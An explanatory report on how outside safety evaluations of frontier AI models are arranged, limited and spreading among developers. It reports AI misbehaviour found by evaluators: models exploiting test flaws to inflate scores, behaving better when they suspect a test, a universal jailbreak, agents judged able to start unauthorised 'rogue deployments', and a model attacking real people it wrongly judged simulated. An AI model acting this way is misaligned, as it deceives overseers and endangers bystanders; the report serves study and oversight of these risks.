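# How independent safety evaluations spread across competing AI developers

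## What an independent safety evaluation is and who carries it out

An independent safety evaluation is a test or review of an AI developer's models or safety practices by an outside body, the evaluator, that the developer does not own or govern. The developer is the company that trains and releases the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers also run their own safety tests, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on them: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and where to direct safety research next. Outside evaluators provide evidence for the same decisions. They have less reason than the developer to judge its models favorably, and they sometimes find problems its staff missed.

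In most cases the developer decides whether to let evaluators in. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as a new class of professionals that policymakers increasingly turn to. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outsiders, while questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

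### What evaluators test

Much of the work concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model could do that would help someone cause serious harm, such as planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's evaluator, the AI Security Institute, describes several methods. In the cheapest, the model answers a set of questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In a "capture the flag" task, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may also spend days probing the model by hand. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

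A capability score depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the British institute raised a model's budget on hacking tasks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the largest budget, so the lower score had understated the model's ability. Scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the longest task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

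Evaluators also test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and refusals meant to keep users from reaching dangerous capabilities. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. They used it to get forbidden hacking content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They built part of the attack with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

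It is harder to test whether a model tends to act against its developer's intentions when nobody has asked it to, which is Apollo Research's speciality. Its *Scheming research* records a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend). OpenAI reports that Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose when it understood that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly. But Apollo also read its reasoning traces, the working notes a model produces before it answers, and found at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. This weakens the evidence from its correct answers, since a model that suspects a test may behave differently without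 one.

Finally, an evaluator can examine the developer itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing models alone misses much of the risk, because harm can also come from stolen model files, poor internal decisions, or a model that the company uses but never sells. It proposes that auditors check a company's safety claims against non-public records and staff interviews. OpenAI's stated position goes partway towards this. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants outsiders to review its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of some activity, and to check whether its teams kept to the conditions in those arguments.

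### Before release, after release, and inside the company

Testing before release can catch a problem while the developer can still fix it easily, but the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation and has to finish before the launch date. After release, anyone with an account can test the model without permission. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains reports on 78 models. In its tests, single attempts to get past the safeguards on chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 percent of the time with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

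Developers also use new models internally, often before the public sees them, and outsiders have had the least visibility into this use. An embedded evaluation is meant to change that by having the evaluator's staff work inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI, looking at models during training, testing and internal use.

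### One evaluation from start to finish

Developers usually sign one-off contracts with evaluators. The public rarely sees the terms, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Together with the British institute's account, it shows how a typical pre-release evaluation runs.

1. Agreement. The evaluator signs a contract and a non-disclosure agreement, so that the developer can share confidential material. *The developer decides* whether to invite anyone, whom to invite and which risks the work covers. A developer that picks the evaluator most likely to be lenient is engaging in evaluator shopping.

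2. Access. The evaluator receives checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers on safety, that assessors of its o3 model got early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, teams testing biology and hacking received versions with and without safety measures, because a model that refuses every question reveals little about what it knows. *The developer decides* which versions to share, how much of the model's reasoning to show, and how long before launch to start.

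3. Tests. The evaluator picks its own methods and runs them. Under a pilot scheme at the AI Security Institute, automated tests take one to two weeks including the write-up. A worrying result triggers a further one to two weeks of partly manual work, and the deepest tests take several weeks more. *The developer decides* how much of that the calendar allows, and whether to grant any extra access the evaluator asks for along the way.

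4. Draft report. The evaluator writes up its findings, and the developer reads them for factual errors and confidential details. The principles OpenAI published in September 2026 also give developers time to fix problems before the public hears of them, as Constantin reported. *The developer decides* what to fix, what to dispute and what to leave alone.

5. Redaction. A redaction right is a developer's contractual power to remove confidential material from an evaluator's public report. The contract excerpts from 2025 go further. Evaluators had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the definition of confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and snapshots. Read literally, that covers results from an early checkpoint even after the finished model is on sale. *The developer decides* what the public may read.

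6. Release decision. The developer weighs the findings alongside its own tests. *The developer decides* whether to launch, delay, add safeguards or drop the model. The evaluator has no vote.

7. Publication. The developer summarises the outside findings in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks that comes out with the model. *The developer decides* what that summary contains. Some evaluators also publish their own reports, as METR did on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on OpenAI's o1.

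Although the evaluator controls the tests and the first draft, the developer controls most of the conditions around them. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of any assessment that uses non-public information. The results still have some value. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak and METR's discovery of cheating by GPT-5.4 both became public even though they were awkward for OpenAI.

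### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluators are small research organisations, most of them nonprofits. METR measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming. SecureBio focuses on biology, and its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model answers questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Transluce studies model behaviour and builds tools for others to do the same.

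Companies do similar work. Irregular has tested OpenAI's models for hacking ability, and Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect new attacks, which it uses in its own tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

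Government institutes are the third kind of evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its testing team in late 2023 and can bring national-security expertise that private evaluators lack. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names as one of the company's testing partners. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union.

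### Why adoption is a matter of degree

In November 2026 OpenAI said that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who thought the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The dispute was about how much independent evaluation OpenAI had accepted, not whether it had accepted any.

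Adoption, then, needs describing along four dimensions.

Frequency is how often evaluation happens, which may be once, at every major release, or continuously. It matters because the developer's updates to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues.

An evaluator's access can range from the product any customer can buy, to versions without safeguards and the model's private reasoning, to training records and interviews with staff. The same paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much an auditor has to rely on the company's word. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

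Freedom to publish covers both the findings and the conditions behind them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends as much openness as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and for others to repeat it where they can. An evaluator that cannot publish a finding may still be free to tell readers that something is missing. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treated it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

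Evaluations also differ in the consequences of a bad result. The developer may simply file the report, or it may have to stop a release until the problem is fixed. Consequences are the hardest dimension to observe from outside, since a developer can truthfully report that an evaluation "informed" a decision it would have made anyway.

A developer can score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a company that invites evaluators to every launch but gives them only three days and no right to publish scores high on the frequency of evaluation but low on its extent.

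### Standards, certificates and ways to fake them

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that companies may follow but are not legally required to. Stationers sell A4 paper, for example, because customers want sheets that fit their printers. Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own work, such as AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 when it documents the terms of its pilot.

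Certification goes further than evaluation because an outside body states that a company or product meets a standard, as with the Fairtrade mark on coffee. AI evaluations do not yet do this. In its early account, the AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for an evaluation to certify a model as safe. A clean result means that the testers, with the access and time they had, did not find the problem they were looking for.

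Capture happens when a standard or an overseer comes to favor the interests of the companies it governs. For example, if most members of a town's taxi commission own taxis, they can vote every year that the town needs no more taxis without breaking any rule, because they write the rules.

Symbolic adoption means taking on a practice for show without changing day-to-day decisions. An AI developer would be doing this if it commissioned evaluations and cited them in its announcements, but launched on the planned date whatever the results. Brundage and colleagues warn of this danger when they say that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

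### What a developer stands to lose and gain

Delay is the most obvious drawback for developers. Gray Swan's newest reports, on models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are dated one day apart in November 2026, and when rivals move at that pace, several weeks of outside testing is a long time to wait. Access also creates a risk of leaks, because every outsider who sees an unreleased model or a training method could lose or reveal it. Companies routinely manage this risk when they open their books to financial auditors and their networks to hired hackers. Embarrassment is harder to manage by contract, because a useful evaluator will sometimes find problems that embarrass the developer.

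Developers weigh these drawbacks against gains in trust and expertise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, lists greater confidence in safety claims, independent methods and additional expertise among the benefits of outside assessment. Outside expertise helps because few companies employ enough virologists to judge a model's knowledge of virology. Trust matters more to developers whose customers or regulators already have doubts.

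Outside testing can also protect a developer from blame. If a model later causes harm, the developer can show that it took care, which should help with courts, regulators and the press. But the evaluator's report is also a dated record of what the developer knew, so a developer that ignored a warning in it may end up worse off than if it had never had the model tested.

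## How evaluators expect their work to change what developers do

An evaluator cannot stop a release, so it needs another way to influence what developers do. An organisation's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects its work to produce the result it wants. Evaluators have published several of these theories, and most evaluators rely on more than one at a time.

*Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) is an early statement of how evaluations could change what developers do. Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, the team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that became METR in December 2023. She gave two reasons why a company might release a catastrophically dangerous model without meaning any harm. Its staff might wrongly believe the model was safe, or they might know the risk but go ahead because they expected a rival to do something just as dangerous.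 A good enough test would prevent the mistake. It would also relieve the pressure from rivals, provided that companies agreed in advance which safeguards to adopt once a model reached a given result.

The team first tested whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one task, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to improve the program running it. The model sensibly searched a file for the relevant code, got a blank result, and then summarized matches that did not exist. Barnes concluded that the model was safe only because it was not capable enough to be dangerous.

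### Changing the release decision

The most direct theory is that an evaluator finds a danger before launch and tells the developer, which then delays the model, adds safeguards or drops it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds that testing also helps research. Developers who catch a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) before it does damage can correct their methods and try again, whereas without such tests they would have to succeed on the first attempt.

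This chain is most likely to fail between the evaluator's finding and the developer's decision. Apollo wrote that if auditors' recommendations led to no safety improvements, "there is not much point in doing audits". It assumed that regulation would eventually force developers to act. The testing step is also under strain, as some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

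If evaluations influenced developers as evaluators expect, developers would change launch dates or safeguards after an outsider reported a problem. The influence would be clearest when the developer's own staff had missed the problem, since a developer that already knew about it might have made the same change anyway.

### Informing the public and governments

Evaluators can also influence developers indirectly by publishing what they find. Officials and voters learn about a risk, and the developer changes its practices because of new rules or public pressure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...".

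METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

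Such findings do reach people in power. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. The theory's doubtful step is that informed people will then act. A senator can understand the risk and still lack the votes, or think other matters are more urgent. A government decision would support the theory if it cited an evaluator's finding and concerned a risk that officials had not already planned to address.

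### Setting a norm that rivals copy

In July 2026 Apollo Research called for outside assessments of training runs, the processes that produce models, to become "a standard part of frontier AI safety" (*All Science Papers*). A practice might become standard without a law. One developer could accept it, and the evaluator could work out terms that protect the developer's secrets. Other developers might then follow as journalists, customers and employees ask why they have not done the same.

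METR says many developers have already adopted policies built on its idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states in advance what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. METR described these policies in September 2023. By February 2025, the list in its *Updates* included safety policies from eight companies, among them Amazon, Meta and xAI.

A developer can write a policy without showing anything to an outsider, but independent evaluation requires more. Imitation is most likely to fail here, because a rival can copy the announcement while offering a shorter visit, fewer records and no right to publish. By September 2026 key AI companies had committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), so the terms of that access are now more informative than the promises. If the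 norm were spreading, later adopters would match or exceed the first developer's terms, and some would do so without a new law or a large customer forcing them.

### Preparing methods and people for later laws

In 2023, Barnes planned to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, get "some friendly labs" to sign up, and then ask lawmakers to make the standards mandatory. Barnes argued that officials would be glad someone else had already done the tedious work.

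METR has already done some of the preparation. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), its staff contributed to the AEF-1 standard and to STREAM, which sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. METR also advises the European AI Office under a paid contract, and at least one government unit uses its software to run evaluations. In its *AI Action Plan comment* of March 2025, METR asked the US government to prepare for possibly requiring outside oversight of safety plans above some threshold of scale.

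The most likely failure is that lawmakers adopt the practice in a weak form. Voluntary arrangements contain only what developers were willing to accept, so a law that copies them may make their limits permanent, including short testing periods and rules that require the developer's approval before publication. Under a law that fulfilled Barnes's plan, regulators would use methods that evaluators developed in voluntary work and hire people who learned them there. The law would also give evaluators rights that developers had refused to grant by contract.

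### Making a mutual slowdown verifiable

Several developers might each be willing to slow down if the others did, but none can see what is happening inside the others. METR warns that decision-makers might "see danger but fail to coordinate on averting it", and wants to help provide ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk. Apollo Research suggested that an auditor working with several companies could show each one that "others aren't racing ahead irresponsibly". Barnes hoped that agreements tied to evaluation results might provide about an extra year, at a time when capable models could help with safety research.

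For a slowdown to work, developers have to agree on a limit, let evaluators check compliance, and trust the results enough to keep to the limit themselves. Catching a developer that cheats is the step most likely to fail. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it had to assume good faith for many of the company's answers, and it said its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Developers would have much more reason to try during a slowdown. Verifying compliance would probably require the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed, which is not yet feasible.

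The most persuasive evidence would be a case where an evaluator exposed a violation the developer had concealed. Weaker evidence would be a developer slowing down on condition that its rivals did too, and citing outside verification as its reason for trusting them.

### How METR's aims changed

METR's early plan depended heavily on developers' cooperation, and its first evaluations showed how little cooperation it could count on. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did not audit OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude in 2023, although many people believed it had. Non-disclosure agreements covered its evaluations, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect deployment. OpenAI provided early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. METR also could not fine-tune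 the model (train it further) to see what it was capable of.

METR said at the time that developers' willingness to share access and information limited its work more than its own capacity or expertise did. It said this was especially true of requests that would have taken little of its time, such as going through a checklist of good practice with a developer or placing an observer inside the company.

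METR then broadened what it assessed. In January 2025 it argued that testing before public release was an inadequate framework, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Later that year it planned regular assessments of whole companies, which it would combine into a public judgment about the industry. By December 2026 it introduced itself with the sentence "We inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems." It still tests models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so it has not given up on influencing developers directly. But it now puts informing the public first, whereas in 2023 Barnes presented the work mainly as a way to get companies to recognise danger and agree on what to do about it.

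Capacity has become a bigger problem since then. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from inside METR that it and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. The money will help it meet requests, but won't give it deeper access when a developer offers only a narrow test.

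### Whether evaluation gives false reassurance

Critics worry that evaluations could make people less careful, an objection Apollo Research raised against its own plans. The public might think a test had shown more than it did, or developers might knowingly use audits as "fig leaves". Developers might also do less safety work of their own because they expected outsiders to catch problems, and then blame the auditor after an accident.

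The confusion over GPT-4 shows that this can happen without deception. METR had never claimed to be an auditor, but people still assumed it was overseeing the company.

Apollo replied that auditors could communicate carefully and improve their methods, that governments could license auditors, and that regulators could choose the auditor instead of the developer. The last two need a law. Careful communication needs no law, but an evaluator's caveats probably reach fewer people than a developer's launch announcement. The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, agrees that outside assessments do not replace a company's internal safety processes.

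A weak evaluation does harm if a regulator would otherwise have demanded stronger evidence. But if everyone would otherwise have taken the developer's word, even a limited outside test is an improvement, as long as readers can find out how limited it was.

### Whether evaluators speed up AI development

To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to get it to perform well, and developers or criminals could use the same techniques. Barnes acknowledged this in 2023 and added that companies might compete to raise any published score, even one that measured something bad. The team's precautions were to keep techniques private by default, protect its information, and have a board of people outside the project check whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Barnes also argued that the harm would be small as long as evaluators did only a small share of the work on improving models.

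That last reply applies better to techniques than to publicity. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who had contributed a task to METR's test suite, objects to METR's best-known result, its graph of rising time horizons. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, cited the graph in January 2026 as the "one exponential curve to bet on". The essay concludes that the graph has probably attracted investment in AI. It compares the graph to Moore's law, a prediction of steady progress in computer chips that chip companies turned into a target because each feared falling behind. The essay also offers the counter-argument that governments use the graph too, and may be better aligned with their citizens than companies are.

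One reader replied that METR published the graph in March 2025, after the release of the models it covered, so it could not have caused the trend it first described. The reader added that progress depends on computing power and data, whatever anyone believes about a graph. The point about timing is correct, but the graph could still have sped up later progress by attracting investors, who supply much of the money for computing power. Nobody has measured how much of that money the graph attracted, so the size of the harm is a guess. The essay does approve of METR's tests of how well humans and software can monitor a model, because a developer that wants a better score on them has to make its model easier to oversee.

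### Why a test cannot prove safety

Since scores depend on how hard the evaluator tries, a model's failure at a dangerous task does not show that it lacks the ability. Apollo wrote in 2023 that audits could "only prove the presence of dangerous capabilities rather than their absence". If developers keep adjusting and retesting models until they pass, some that pass may be especially good at deceiving testers. Apollo suggested keeping some tests secret and using them rarely. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect. It noted that improvements after a model's initial training can change its performance, which makes earlier results hard to interpret.

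Barnes answered that evaluators could rule out some dangers without proving safety in general. For example, a model that loses track of a simple file search is not going to take over a data centre. If evaluators suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can fine-tune it on the task, and Barnes thought that only an extremely capable model could resist improving. This argument was reasonable for text-davinci-003, but it is weaker now that METR itself thinks agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Evaluators increasingly have to ask whether a capable model would misbehave and whether anyone would catch it, which is harder to test.

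### Models that suspect a test

Safety evaluations are becoming harder partly because models often suspect they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 did when Apollo evaluated it. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suspicion alone does not invalidate a result, because a model could suspect a test and behave as it would anyway. Anthropic's own audit looked for cases in which internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) pointed out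 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less often when told it is being tested. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task that tempts models to take a shortcut. Adding one line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, so the results do not establish how Fable 5.2 behaves in general, but they do show that an evaluator could badly underestimate cheating if the model recognised the test.

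Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell the simulated transcripts from real use. But these were older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the 96 percent figure suggests that realism is getting harder to achieve.

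Bad behaviour is informative even when a model believes its situation is not real. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Evaluators should be cautious about giving a model credit for behaving well when it believes it is being tested.

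Evaluators can also look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal computations. They could then look for awareness that the model never writes down, or suppress that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. If a model's weights are not public, only its developer can grant this access, so evaluators will depend more on developers' consent as models get better at recognising tests.

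## Which developers have let evaluators in, and on what terms

OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest public record of letting evaluators in. In early 2023 METR's team tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By October 2026 six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Less is public about other developers, partly because some do not name their testers.

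Evaluators have gained access faster than they have gained the freedom to write about it. In each of the four main arrangements of 2026, the developer kept some power to remove confidential material from what evaluators published. The arrangements differ in how much the developer may remove and what the evaluator may tell readers about the removals.

### METR's list of model reports

METR keeps a dated list of its reports on individual models and marks whether it did each one in partnership with the developer. In November 2026 the list had fifteen reports. Of the twelve done in partnership, seven covered only OpenAI's models, three covered only Anthropic's, and two covered both companies' models. METR wrote the other three without company involvement, on models from DeepSeek and on the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

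METR published its partnership reports at uneven intervals. After the March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude, the next, on GPT-4o, came almost seventeen months later, in August 2024. METR published three in 2024 and six in 2025, but only two in 2026 up to November, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

This list is an incomplete record of which developers allow testing, because it omits any test that never led to a public report. METR keeps its unpublished work secret even internally. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and that they refer to it by a codename. Readers also can't tell whether a missing developer refused METR or METR never asked. Google DeepMind has no entry, for example, although other outsiders tested its Gemini 2.5 Pro.

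The list is better evidence of how evaluations affected OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Both have gone back to METR repeatedly over more than three years, and they probably would have stopped if the reports had hurt them badly or their secrets had leaked during the visits.

### What eight developers disclosed in late 2025

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight developers' models, using company documents and the developers' answers to a survey. The table shows its findings and adds METR's work for the three companies where the institute found no mention of outside testing.

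| Developer and model | Outside testers | Timing | Deepest access recorded | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes | Before release, but finished after wide internal use | A version without safety training or filters; longest access two to three weeks | Evaluators, after company review; OpenAI had the final say over its system card |
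| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Before release | Early snapshots of the model | Evaluators, after company review; Anthropic also wrote its own summary |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | Before release | The model with safety filters off; longest access three to five weeks | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed groups | Before wide internal use | A version without safety training or filters; longest access over five weeks | Evaluators, after company review |
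| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Before wide internal use | A version without safety training or filters, with no limit on queries | Evaluators, without approval, after release |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned; METR assessed an internal model in early 2026 | Not tied to a release | The model's raw reasoning and non-public records | METR, using confidential facts that Meta had approved |
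| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned; METR tested it without the company | After release | The public model | METR |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned; METR tested earlier Qwen models without the company | After release | The public models | METR |

The institute used the European Union's AI Code of Practice as its standard. The code's examples of adequate access include a model's activations and gradients, the internal numbers that show how a model processes a request and how training would change it. None of the eight entries records an outsider receiving these. Evaluators say they increasingly need this white-box access as models get better at recognising tests, but in late 2025 even the most open developers were still offering conversations with a less restricted model.

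By its own account, xAI gave its testers more time than OpenAI did, and they finished before xAI's own staff began using the model widely. But because xAI did not name the testers, outsiders cannot ask them what they found or whether they had the full five weeks. OpenAI named nine groups, and METR published its own report on GPT-5. A report by a named evaluator is more useful to outsiders than a few extra weeks of testing that only the company can confirm.

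Google DeepMind's arrangement kept the evaluators furthest from the public. They chose their own methods and could work with the filters off. They then gave their analyses and raw data to Google's experts, who rated the severity of any harm and wrote the reports. The public can read Google's account of the findings, but the evaluators are unnamed and there is no way to check whether they would have described their findings the same way.

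Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from tests on an unreleased model, which are the tests that require its cooperation. They may publish results from tests on a released model without approval, but this permission adds little because anyone with an account can do the same.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the institute, or stated publicly, that they do not store the testers' prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. This protects the evaluators' tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then measure very little.

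Of the three Chinese developers, only Z.ai reported outside testing, by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the country's industry ministry. Z.ai said the tests covered "general safety issues". It also reported the loosest publication rule of all eight developers. A state academy seems unlikely to use that freedom to embarrass a leading Chinese company, so the rule alone is weak evidence of what the public will learn.

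The institute's comparison did not cover Amazon, Microsoft or Mistral, a French developer. METR names Amazon among the five companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, although Amazon has no entry on METR's list of model reports. Microsoft appears in the institute's record as a tester. Its red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, was one of the nine that examined GPT-5. Mistral is not on METR's list either, but its absence from both sources does not show who has or hasn't tested its models.

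### From testing models to inspecting companies

Outside evaluators used to see mostly the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeats METR's objection that this is too late, and adds that it is too narrow. Much of the risk depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot check either.

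METR's published work has moved in this direction. By early November 2026, it had published only two model reports that year, but seven reviews or tests, each covering one company's risk reports, monitoring or research speed. Six of the seven concerned Anthropic, perhaps partly because Anthropic tends to publish long risk reports that reviewers can check.

The reviews introduced a useful arrangement in which the evaluator reads the confidential version of a company's argument and the public gets the redacted version along with the evaluator's opinion of it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both versions, so METR could see exactly what the redacted one left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, covers Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument. METR received Anthropic's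 report on March 3 and published the review nine days later.

Anthropic was not guaranteed a favourable review. In February 2026, it argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR (2026) thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

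Evaluators also began testing companies' internal defences. According to METR's updates, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times and were able to say so publicly.

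### METR's pilot with four companies

The broadest arrangement so far has been METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report* covers whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission.

According to METR, each company gave it access to the most capable model the company was using internally, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved the confidential facts that METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report about all four.

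None of the companies had the right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing, so it had more independence this time.

The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The report begins with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. Readers have to trust that statement and METR's judgement of what was important.

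METR also allowed any company to leave without the public finding out, at any point before the company had approved its information for the report. This presumably made it easier to recruit participants, but a developer that disliked what METR was finding could have left, and the report would then make the industry look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers couldn't tell from the published report if it had.

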